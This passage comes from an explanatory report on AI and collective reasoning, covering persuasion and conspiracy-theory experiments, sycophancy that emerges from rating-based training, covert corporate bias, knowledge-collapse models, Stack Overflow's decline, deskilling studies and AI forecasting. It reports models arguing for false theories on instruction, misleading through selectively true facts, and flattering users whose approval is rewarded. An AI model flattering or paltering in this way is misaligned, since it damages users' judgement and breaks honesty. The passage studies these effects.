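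This is encouraging because investigators had released so little about the man who shot at Trump. With few facts to offer, the AI more often advised people not to jump to conclusions, or asked what evidence would change their minds. The evidence on lasting effects is mixed. Two months later, people who had talked to the AI about the first attempt on Trump were less likely to expect a cover-up of a second one. But talking to it about Kirk had no clear effect on people's beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

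The same methods can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI system then argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The first three studies used different versions of GPT-4o.

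| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two studies, arguments for a theory and arguments against it did not differ significantly in their average effect. Large changes of mind were more often toward the truth. In the first study, 16% of those who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. False beliefs were also easy to correct. When the AI rebutted its own false claims immediately afterwards, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

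Instructing the AI to be accurate created a clear asymmetry, partly because the AI sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. When it did defend the theory, it was less convincing than before but still increased belief. It could pick out suspicious facts and leave out the context that explained them. Philosophers and psychologists use the term "paltering" for misleading people with true statements in this way.

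In the fourth study, newer models differed greatly in how often they argued for the conspiracy theory when told to. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually did, and each increased belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 did so only about a fifth of the time. It more often argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average. The asymmetry therefore depends heavily on choices that each developer makes separately.

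People were more careful about what they would say in public. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of participants who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. After the AI argued for a theory, that share rose by less than 9 points with every model, and no rise was statistically significant. Participants only wrote mock posts, so their real behaviour might differ. But if people hesitate to repeat doubtful claims, false beliefs may spread more slowly from person to person than true ones, even when AI instils both equally well.

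### Flattery that nobody intended

Sycophancy can arise from ordinary training. Developers ask people to rate or compare a chatbot's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the chatbot so its answers score well. If people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree with users.

For example, a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest answer earns 4 points out of 5. An answer that praises the plan earns 5 if the user misses the flaw and 1 if they notice it. If *q* is the chance that they notice, praise earns on average

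5 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* = 5 − 4*q*

This is more than 4 when *q* is below 25%. Training would then discourage flattery about obvious mistakes but encourage it about mistakes people are unlikely to notice, where they most need an honest answer.

The persuasion experiments suggest that people notice few errors. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied. The 2025 study shows that training on people's reactions can reduce accuracy. Its second model predicted changes of opinion instead of approval, and using it to select replies lowered the share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points in the freely available models.

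Users seem to reward agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that flattering models could worsen people's judgement, yet participants had more trust in their competence and honesty. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an AI with an objective manner an average of 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one, and were less satisfied with the objective AI.

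The second result has more than one explanation. The ordinary version of the AI, which was not instructed to flatter, was as popular as the flattering ones. It may already have been flattering enough to please people, or people may have disliked the objective version's tone. A system that disagreed politely might lose much less approval. Conversations were about equally long with every version, so flattery did not keep people talking longer.

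A propagandist pushes everyone towards the same view, while a sycophantic chatbot encourages each user in the view they already hold. If flattery only makes a thousand voters with independent opinions more confident, the majority vote stays the same. The harm is greater when one person decides alone, or when people need to change their minds before a vote. If a head of government asks a chatbot whether an AI system is safe to deploy and hints at the answer they want, the chatbot may withhold a warning that no other adviser could have given. Widespread flattery may also make disagreements last longer, because each side keeps hearing that it is right.

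### Deliberate use by campaigns, companies and governments

According to sources that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. These reports don't establish that AI has changed the result of an election, and the persuasion experiments measured opinions and donations, not votes.

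A company could influence people more through an assistant they already trust, and could do so without lying. An assistant owned by a firm that sells AI labour might mention the costs of AI rights in 60% of its answers and the benefits in 40%. Each answer could be accurate, and no user could detect the bias from a few conversations. Detecting it would require comparing thousands. The conspiracy experiments show that several leading models will argue for false claims when told to, but it is still a forecast that a company will secretly use this ability on the public.

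Giving everyone the same AI would not solve this problem. Hackenburg and colleagues note that if both sides in a dispute rely on the same few systems, the suppliers can favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. *Sophistry on steroids?* calls the arguments a society uses to discuss important questions a "marketplace of arguments", and warns that a few powerful actors could dominate it. But if skilled persuasion becomes cheap, a small charity could compete with a rich lobby that could previously hire better advocates.

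Governments could also use AI to silence opponents without persuading anyone. Suppose 60 of 100 officials privately doubt that a new system is safe, but software monitors all their messages and only one doubter in ten dares to speak up. An official who listens to colleagues will hear 6 doubts and up to 40 endorsements, and may conclude that almost everyone is confident. The group loses what the other 54 doubters could have told it, even if nobody changes their mind about the system. It is uncertain how much AI surveillance will discourage dissent in practice, but it would remove the need to pay people to read and listen, a cost that has limited older forms of surveillance.

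### The case that these fears are exaggerated

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI misinformation were overblown, because people have limited demand for it and limited attention to give it. Anyone who wants false stories can already find plenty, and producing more does not make other people read them.

The persuasion experiments are consistent with much of this argument. Researchers paid the participants, who in the 2026 studies spent a median of 14 minutes discussing policy by text. Few voters would do that in their free time. Hackenburg and colleagues add that persuaders may struggle to reach people at all if platforms verify their users. They also note that messages differ far more in how often people see them than in how persuasive they are, so reach may matter more than skill.

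A slight bias in a popular assistant could influence average opinion more than a highly persuasive chatbot that few people choose to talk to. As a rough calculation, if 2% of an electorate talks to a campaign's chatbot and each person moves by 12.9 points, average opinion across the electorate moves by about 0.26 points. After ten months, when 1.9 points of each person's shift remain, the average shift is 0.04 points. If half the electorate uses an assistant that moves each of them by one point, average opinion moves by 0.5 points.

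The main reply to the sceptics is that their argument is about articles, images and posts that compete for attention, whereas people bring their own questions to an assistant and may talk to it every day. If a monthly conversation added 10 points each time and 40% of the total remained by the next one, the total would level off at about 17 points after each conversation and 7 just before the next. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up in this way. In the quiz experiment, people followed Claude's wrong suggestions less as the quiz went on, which suggests that a persuader who is often caught out would lose influence.

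The sceptical case is therefore strongest for mass-produced false content and weakest for a trusted assistant with a subtle bias. It also gives little reassurance about decisions that involve few people, because a lobbyist who wants to change one minister's mind about AI regulation does not need to reach millions of voters.

### Whether persuasive AI makes arguments worthless

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that once highly persuasive but unreliable AI is common, people lose their warrant, or justification, for beliefs they form by listening to arguments, even if they resist every false claim. The prevalence of such AI is what philosophers call an undercutting defeater, a fact that removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. For example, someone who sees a wall that looks red has good reason to think it is red, but much less reason after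 learning that a red lamp is shining on it, even though the wall may still be red.

Probability theory gives one way to make the argument precise. After someone hears a convincing argument for a claim, the odds that the claim is true should become

new odds = old odds × (chance of such an argument if the claim is true ÷ chance of such an argument if it is false)

A convincing argument is evidence for a claim only to the extent that such arguments are easier to find for true claims than for false ones. Suppose a human advocate can find a convincing argument for 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Finding one is then three times as likely if the claim is true, so a claim that was 50% likely becomes 75% likely. If an AI system can find a convincing argument for 95% of claims, whether they are true or false, the claim stays at 50%, even if the AI's argument is far more impressive.

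Checking the AI's arguments can restore their value as evidence. If a check exposes four-fifths of the AI's false arguments and never rejects a sound one, a convincing argument survives for 95% of true claims and 19% of false ones. The ratio is now 5, so a claim that was 50% likely becomes 83% likely. An unreliable AI with a good check would be a better source of evidence than the human advocate without one. The philosophical argument therefore fails for mathematical proofs that a computer can verify, and it is weak wherever people can test a prediction or look up a source.

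A person may be able to check only part of an AI's argument. Spending two minutes on each of the 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation would take more than an hour. Automatic fact-checking could save time, but every claim could pass even if the argument misleads by omission. To notice the omission, the person would need to know what a fair account would have included. Moral arguments are even harder to check. An argument that digital minds deserve no protection may rest on a principle that no experiment can test, and a thoughtful person may be unable to find the flaw even if there is one.

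People are not always more critical of arguments they think come from AI. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 participants, summarised in ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, AI's arguments reduced false beliefs whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a human. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026), however, found that people who suspected AI involvement were more critical of arguments. People who keep trusting persuasive systems may hold on to beliefs they no longer have good grounds for, while people who distrust all such systems will reject sound warnings along with false ones.

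The quiz experiment suggests that people can sometimes learn to reject an AI's wrong advice without also rejecting its correct advice. After participants stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Over the whole quiz, they became significantly less likely to follow its wrong suggestions but stayed about as likely to follow its correct ones. They could tell the difference because they already knew some of the answers. The less people know on their own, the harder it will be for them to notice when a persuasive AI is wrong.

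## Reliance on AI and the stock of human knowledge

People who know a subject well are harder to mislead about it, but good AI advice gives people less reason to learn it. Suppose a programmer asks an AI system to fix a fault in her code. Yang and colleagues call handing over a task in this way cognitive offloading. After several years, she may also have lost the skill to find such faults without help. She may also have stopped posting her solutions on a public website, where other programmers could have learned from them.

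Only the missing posts are a direct loss to the collective. Handing a task to AI can free someone for harder work, and losing a skill may do no harm if they never need it again. For example, few sailors still navigate by the stars, but ships still reach port. A lost skill can become a collective loss later, though, because someone who no longer works through faults has little to write about them and can't teach a beginner.

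### How good advice can shrink shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how this could happen across a society. In each period, a new generation makes decisions that call for two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease develops, is useful to everyone, while context-specific knowledge, such as a particular patient's symptoms, concerns one situation. Each kind is worth more to someone who has the other. In the baseline version, context-specific knowledge is worth nothing alone, just as a doctor who has noted every symptom can't choose a treatment without understanding the disease.

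Effort produces both kinds of knowledge at once. A doctor who works through a puzzling case finds out what is wrong with her patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge. She does all the work, but other people get nearly all the benefit of the general knowledge, so she ignores that benefit when deciding how hard to work. Economists call such an effect on others an externality. Because of it, people learn less than would be best for society even without AI.

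AI advice about the patient gives the doctor much of what she would have found out herself, so she sensibly works less hard on the case. She may still treat the patient better than before. But she also contributes less to medical knowledge, and in the baseline version AI does nothing to replace that contribution. General knowledge has the opposite effect on effort, because the more doctors know about diseases, the more each one gains from studying her patient closely.

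Old general knowledge also loses value as the world changes. New diseases appear, and investors meet new financial products. Acemoglu and colleagues combine learning and change in one equation:

1/X' = 1/(X + λE) + Σ²

X is the present stock of general knowledge, and X' is the next period's stock. λE is the learning that people add, and Σ² is the drift, or how much the world changes between periods. The stock measures precision, so 1/X is society's remaining uncertainty. Learning reduces this uncertainty, and drift increases it.

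### A worked example

Let the drift be 2/3. If the stock is 1 and people add learning of 2, the next stock is

1/X' = 1/(1 + 2) + 2/3 = 1, so X' = 1

Learning of 2 is therefore just enough to sustain a stock of 1. Now suppose people start to rely on AI advice and their learning falls to 0.25. The stock falls to 0.68 in the next period and 0.57 in the one after, and then approaches 0.5. At that level the decline stops, since

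1/X' = 1/(0.5 + 0.25) + 2/3 = 2, so X' = 0.5

The example so far keeps learning at 0.25 as the stock falls. In the model, learning would fall too, because a lower stock makes effort less worthwhile. Suppose learning is always twice the cube of the stock, so that it is 2 at a stock of 1 and 0.25 at a stock of 0.5. This rule is simpler than the formula of Acemoglu and colleagues but produces the same kind of behaviour. The table compares learning under this rule with the learning needed to keep each stock constant, and shows what happens if better AI advice reduces learning by a fifth at every stock.

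| Present stock | Learning needed to keep it | Learning people do | Learning with better AI advice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.25 | 6.25 | 3.91 | 3.13 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Before the AI improves, a society with a knowledge stock of 0.75 learns more than it needs to maintain that stock, which rises to 1. A society with a stock of 0.4 learns too little to maintain it, so the stock falls, which discourages learning further, and the stock eventually disappears. The tipping point is 0.5. A society exactly there would stay there, but any small loss would start the decline. The three steady states are therefore 0, 0.5 and 1.

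With the better AI advice, people learn too little to maintain any stock of general knowledge, so the only steady state left is zero. Acemoglu and colleagues call this state knowledge collapse. The AI's advice about each person's situation is as accurate as ever, but nobody has the general knowledge needed to use it. The long-run stock drops sharply once the reduction in learning passes a threshold. In this example, a society that starts with a stock of 1 ends up with just over 0.75 if learning falls by 11%, but eventually has nothing if it falls by more than about 11.1%.

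### When collapse is possible

Collapse can happen only if people sharply reduce their effort when it brings them less benefit. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the critical elasticity is 4, at which a 1% fall in the benefit of effort reduces effort by about 4%.

When the stock is already small, halving it cuts the benefit of effort by about 29% and the learning needed to maintain the stock by about three quarters. If the elasticity is 4, effort also falls by about three quarters. With a lower elasticity, effort falls by less than the learning needed, so even a tiny stock will grow again. With a higher elasticity, effort falls by more, so a small stock shrinks to nothing. The cube rule in the example corresponds to an elasticity of 6.

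Below the critical elasticity, better AI advice still lowers the stock of human knowledge, but the stock settles at a single positive level wherever it starts. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that professions such as medicine may be safer because years of compulsory training keep effort from falling too far.

The critical elasticity is higher if people's public contributions fall by less than their effort. It rises from 4 to 8 if a programmer who works half as hard on her own bugs still contributes about 71% as much general knowledge. This could happen if she gives up routine problems first and keeps writing about unusual ones.

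Nobody has measured how strongly people respond. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, regard this as the most important gap in the argument. They expect the response to vary between fields, because lawyers and engineers risk their licences and reputations if they stop thinking, while someone who only wants a quick answer does not. The model therefore shows that collapse is possible under certain conditions, not that it is likely.

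### The best accuracy and the value of pooling

Even where collapse is possible, some AI advice is better than none. Under a mild condition on how much people already know about their own situation, long-run welfare rises with the accuracy of AI advice up to a point and then falls. At first, better decisions outweigh the loss of general knowledge. As advice becomes very accurate, further improvements help each person less, while general knowledge becomes scarce and each further loss does more harm. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the model, calls the best level of accuracy a "sweet spot".

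This level may be uncomfortably close to the accuracy that causes complete collapse. When a very large community pools its knowledge, the best accuracy approaches a fixed fraction of that threshold. By the formula of Acemoglu and colleagues, the fraction is above 80% wherever the model contains a collapse trap. A regulator who aimed for the best accuracy without knowing the exact threshold could easily exceed it.

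Acemoglu and colleagues derive a two-phase policy for a society whose stock of knowledge is already too low. A regulator first suppresses AI advice until people have rebuilt the stock, then allows it with a permanent limit on its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that any government could do this, because no company wants to make its product worse, accuracy has many dimensions that are hard to regulate, and countries would struggle to check each other's compliance.

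Better pooling is a more attractive remedy because it has no such drawback in the model. If twice as many people share what they learn, the learning that reaches each of them doubles at any given stock. In the worked example, a society with the better AI can then sustain a stock of 1.25 instead of collapsing, and its tipping point falls to 0.25. Pooling increases the stock directly and also encourages effort, since people who know more gain more from studying their own problems.

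But pooling has diminishing returns. In very large communities, each tenfold increase in the number of people who share knowledge raises the level of AI accuracy that causes collapse by only about the same amount. The method of pooling matters too. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, presents a companion model in which replacing several specialised local aggregators with a single global AI aggregator makes learning worse on at least one subject. A shared system that everyone consults therefore won't necessarily improve on many separate forums, even if it draws on more sources.

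### AI and specialists as sources of general knowledge

The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge is hard to defend. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, has produced results that any biologist can use. Kallel and El Louadi point to comparable systems in mathematics and weather forecasting. They also argue that AI could make people's effort more useful to others, for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report.

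Acemoglu and colleagues consider AI's own contribution in an extension about "synthetic data", by which they mean new data that AI systems generate without human learning. If this adds an amount S in each period, the equation becomes

1/X' = 1/(X + λE + S) + Σ²

In the worked example, if S is 0.25, AI alone sustains a stock of 0.5 even if people learn nothing, so the stock can no longer fall to zero. Under the cube rule, people would respond to the higher stock by learning more, so a society with the better AI advice would settle at a stock of about 0.94 instead of collapsing.

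Even with this extension, more accurate advice still lowers both human effort and the stock of knowledge, and if S is small, a society can remain stuck at a low level. Acemoglu and colleagues think AI is most likely to create real knowledge where a machine can check the results, as in games and formal proofs. Where checking is slow or expensive, AI may mostly repeat and distort what people already know. Much of what a society needs to know for its hardest decisions, such as how a new law will work in practice, is slow or expensive to check.

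People could also supply general knowledge regardless of what AI does. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model learns only to solve their own problems, while real societies also contain people whose main work is maintaining knowledge and passing it on. She compares them to grandmothers, whose help to younger relatives may explain why people live long past the age of having children. For example, an experienced engineer who writes the standards for her profession doesn't stop because AI can solve an individual customer's problem. In the model, such people have the same mathematical role as synthetic data, and even a few of them would prevent the stock of knowledge from falling to zero.

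This is a good reason to doubt that knowledge will vanish completely, but AI may also affect the supply of specialists. Today's senior engineers learned by doing the routine work that AI is now taking over. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Ide (2025) in which automating entry-level tasks interrupts the passing of skills from experts to novices and so slows long-term growth.

The original model is too optimistic in a related way, because it assumes that each generation inherits the whole stock of general knowledge without effort. In reality, students have to learn what their predecessors knew, so a society could keep every textbook and still lose the people who understand them.

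### Questions that people no longer ask in public

The clearest evidence about contributions to shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that activity there fell by about a quarter relative to similar websites in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The decline then became much steeper. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports from the site's database that users asked about 1.34 million questions in 2022 and 109,000 in 2025. In July 2026 they asked 1,442.

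AI is not the only cause. The number of questions had already fallen by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and many new users found the site unwelcoming. But the number then fell by 92% in three years, much faster than before. The figures include only new questions that nobody has deleted, and don't show how many people still read the old answers.

The loss would matter less if it affected only questions that others had already answered. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Before ChatGPT, about a third were basic and 15% were advanced. Three years later, fewer than 7% were basic and 54% were advanced. The share of questions on popular subjects also fell, while the share on subjects about which the site had little material rose.

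Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists while easy knowledge disappears, but this is probably true only of each kind's share of the questions, not of how many are asked. If the paper's percentages applied to the whole site, the number of advanced questions asked each month would have fallen by nearly nine-tenths, from an average of about 17,000 in 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025.

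Earlier data were more encouraging. Knowledge at Wharton describes an analysis of 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023, which found that questions combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9% around ChatGPT's release. This suggests some people used the time they saved to try something new, as critics of the model would expect. However, the data end before most of the decline.

Public contributions may also not keep pace as people produce more. In *Coding Alone?*, Jiang (2026) followed about 38,000 freelance programmers on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, from 2019 to 2025. In earlier years, programmers who produced more code than usual in a quarter also tended to review and comment more on other people's work. After mid-2022, this relationship weakened by about 44%. Among 237 programmers who answered a survey, the weakening began around the time each adopted AI and was greater for heavier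 users. It was also greater for seeking information and fixing faults than for contact with new people.

This does not mean that public participation fell by 44%. The study also could not observe private conversations. Programmers may have moved their discussions to company chat groups, where colleagues can still learn from them. That would be a smaller loss than if they had stopped explaining their solutions to anyone, but still a loss to the public. Kallel and El Louadi consider this uncertainty the main obstacle to interpreting such data.

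Reddit's advice communities did not decline as Stack Overflow did. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 communities that give advice on subjects such as law and personal finance with 90 hobby communities. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the data ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%. There were too few AI-written posts and comments to hide a fall as large as earlier studies had reported.

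Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Activity in different kinds of community was already diverging at about the rate that published studies attributed to ChatGPT. For example, posts in communities for casual curiosity fell by 18% relative to hobby communities after the release, but they had been falling at about that rate for years. An estimate like the 25% for Stack Overflow could therefore include changes unrelated to AI. Earlier trends are a less plausible explanation for the near-disappearance of new questions since then.

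Wikipedia is somewhere in between. PPC Land reports that human visits fell by 8% over a year, while automated visits grew. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study, co-written by two of them, which found that people read and wrote less on subjects where ChatGPT was a good substitute. Ibrahim and Zaki describe the effect on contributions in that study as bounded. An encyclopedia can survive a fall in readers if enough of them still become editors.

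### Skills after people have used AI

Evidence on individual skills is more mixed and comes from small studies. In 2025, Kosmyna and colleagues measured the brain activity of people writing essays with or without a language model. According to Kallel and El Louadi, those who used the model showed weaker connections between brain regions, and most could not quote from the essays they had just written. When they later wrote without help, they did worse than people who had never used the model. But the sample was small, the task was artificial and the experiment was short. Neuroscientists also dispute whether weaker connections indicate impairment, since people doing less work would be expected to show less brain activity.

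*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. The study covered 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the drop may be due to differences between the patients in the two periods.

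A longer trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
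| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. Afterwards they seemed to do better than at the start, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each examination. They had neither learned measurably from the AI nor lost skill because of it. Three of the seven performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the final phase, so their results are uncertain. For the experienced doctors, AI made no clear difference at any stage.

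The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Polish data are compatible with a loss as small as 1.6 percentage points. Before adjustment for differences between patients, the Norwegian data can't exclude a loss of about 5 points among experienced doctors. The studies also measured different growths, and the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A modest loss, or one that occurs only while a doctor expects to have AI help available, would fit both studies.

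People can also learn from AI. In the lung cancer experiment by He and colleagues, trainees who had AI help only in a workshop were later slightly more accurate without it than trainees who never had it. The workshop used AI for teaching, whereas the Norwegian doctors used a tool designed to find growths, not to explain how to find them. Whether people keep what they gain from AI probably depends a good deal on whether it is used to teach them.

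Kallel and El Louadi also cite workplace studies in which AI helped people write faster and customer support staff resolve problems sooner, with the least experienced staff gaining most. These studies measured performance with AI available, so they don't show whether the staff could do the work without it or whether they passed on anything they learned.

### From months to decades

None of this evidence covers more than a few years, but the decline in the model can be very slow. In the worked example with better AI advice, the stock falls from 1 to 0.95 after one period, 0.72 after ten and 0.53 after twenty. A researcher who measured only the first period would see a small loss alongside better decisions, and might reasonably conclude that the AI was beneficial.

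The people in short studies also differ from those who will grow up with AI. The Norwegian doctors had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and most Stack Overflow users learned to program without a chatbot. They can get somewhat out of practice and still recognise a bad answer. A student who has always relied on AI may never learn to do so. Experiments lasting a few months cannot show what happens when such students become the teachers.

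On the other hand, a society has decades to adapt, unlike people in an experiment. Schools can change their examinations, and professions can require practice without AI. Kallel and El Louadi recall that in Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates feared writing would make people forgetful, and that people later had similar fears about printing. Those predictions of decline were wrong. Kallel and El Louadi still see AI as different, because writing stores the results of reasoning, whereas AI can do the reasoning itself.

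Kallel and El Louadi say the mechanism would be in doubt if people consistently used the time they saved to produce harder and more valuable public work, or if heavy use of AI did not reduce public contributions after accounting for private ones. They also expect AI advice in a declining field to eventually become less reliable, because it draws on the same human knowledge. This is their own addition, since the AI's accuracy stays constant in the baseline model.

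If the most important decisions of the AI transition come within the next ten years, people who learned before AI will make many of them, and a slow decline in knowledge will hardly have begun. New subjects are more vulnerable. For example, there is very little general knowledge about whether digital minds can suffer, and in the fragile version of the model, a field that starts below its tipping point never builds a lasting stock of knowledge. But AI also has less to learn from in new fields, so its advice may displace less human effort there. The rising share of Stack Overflow questions about rare subjects is consistent with this, although the pattern could change as AI systems improve.

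## AI tools and rules that could improve collective reasoning

Reliance on AI may leave a government department with fewer people who know their subject well. But AI can give that department a forecast in ten minutes, check a minister's speech before she delivers it, or summarise the objections of thousands of citizens. Whether these tools improve the department's decisions depends on how accurate they are and whether officials can tell when to rely on them.

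### Forecasting

Forecasting is the easiest of these tasks to test, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The Cup is a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, with questions such as whether any European Union country would restrict the building of data centres. Entrants score highest by staying closest to the right answer for the longest time. Jeffrey Liang built the winning program in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

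Most of these systems are ordinary language models inside a program that guides them through a long research process. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking a system made by the company FutureSearch how likely it is that the rate of colds will halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subsidiary agents and read 16 websites, and after five it answered 7%. It explained that scientists would need treatments that worked against more than 200 viruses, regulators would have to approve them in time, people would have to use them against a mild illness, and someone would have to measure the fall. If these four requirements were independent and each had an even chance of being met, the combined probability would be about 6%. A reader who thinks one of them is more likely can raise its probability and recalculate.

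The systems' main advantage is speed. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, reports that an AI agent can do a week of the author's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Agents can also look up how often similar things have happened, while people short of time fall back on intuition. But agents can't open some web pages, and they are sometimes overconfident or misapply probability theory.

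Progress has been quick and uneven. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus bots scored lower than professional forecasters in all four quarterly comparisons, by 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still put people ahead, and projected that AI could overtake its professionals by mid-2027. The Cup doesn't show that AI has already done so, because its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best.

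A more direct comparison is with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. This result is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it. The superforecasters also made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that comparing AI systems with two-year-old forecasts is not the same as testing them against superforecasters now. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute accepts that its estimate becomes less reliable with time and plans a new round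 with superforecasters this autumn.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raises the different problem that forecasters may not improve on a market price they already have. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecasters receive the current market price. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 did worse on these questions than the price they had received, and none reliably did better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Without that allowance, about 26 of 527 forecasters exactly as good as the price would pass an ordinary 5% significance test by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to reliably beating the price. An official who can look up a market price may therefore gain little from an AI forecast. AI forecasts are more likely to help on the many questions that no market covers.

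Some AI developers seem to beat the markets. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But people hear about the developers who win, not about everyone who tried.

### From forecasts to decisions

A legislature usually wants to know what will happen if it passes a law. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions like this about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement, and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

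Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose there is a 20% chance that researchers find signs that new AI systems are dangerous. Governments pause development 80% of the time if researchers find such signs, and 10% of the time if they don't. A pause halves the risk of catastrophe in either case.

| | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause |
|---|---:|---:|
| Researchers find warning signs | 10% | 20% |
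| Researchers find none | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 7% | 3% |

The forecast in the bottom row is correct, because governments mostly pause when the danger is already high. But a minister who reads it may conclude that pausing itself more than doubles the risk. She needs a causal forecast, which compares the same situation with and without the pause, though nobody will ever observe both outcomes.

Many decisions in the AI transition also require forecasts over years, while the Metaculus Cup covers four months. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests how forecasters might look further ahead. For forecasts of the next day's news, AI systems could write, answer and mark a great many practice questions. For events up to a year away, researchers could compare ways of reasoning and teach models the ones that worked. Beyond a year there would be too few results to learn from, so he would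 use the shorter forecasts to find out which kinds of argument tend to lead people to the truth. One team would try to forecast well, while another would make AI advisers as subtly misleading as possible. If people failed to notice the deception, they should assume that a dishonest system could also mislead them about the distant future.

Researchers can also test a method on past events, provided the model doesn't know how they turned out. This is hard to ensure because a newspaper may update an old article in a way that gives away the outcome. *AI Forecasting in 2026* gives reason to doubt several claims that AI beats superforecasters, since the tests behind them may have leaked information like this. Finnveden suggests training models on text in chronological order, which would produce versions with no knowledge of later events.

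AI has already made forecasts cheap enough to change who can use them. A forecast from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Hedge funds have been the quickest buyers so far, Hürriyet Daily News reports in *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, although the forecasting company Mantic has also worked for the British government. One of Preseen's founders worries that Russia or China may have better systems.

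### Checking claims and tracing their sources

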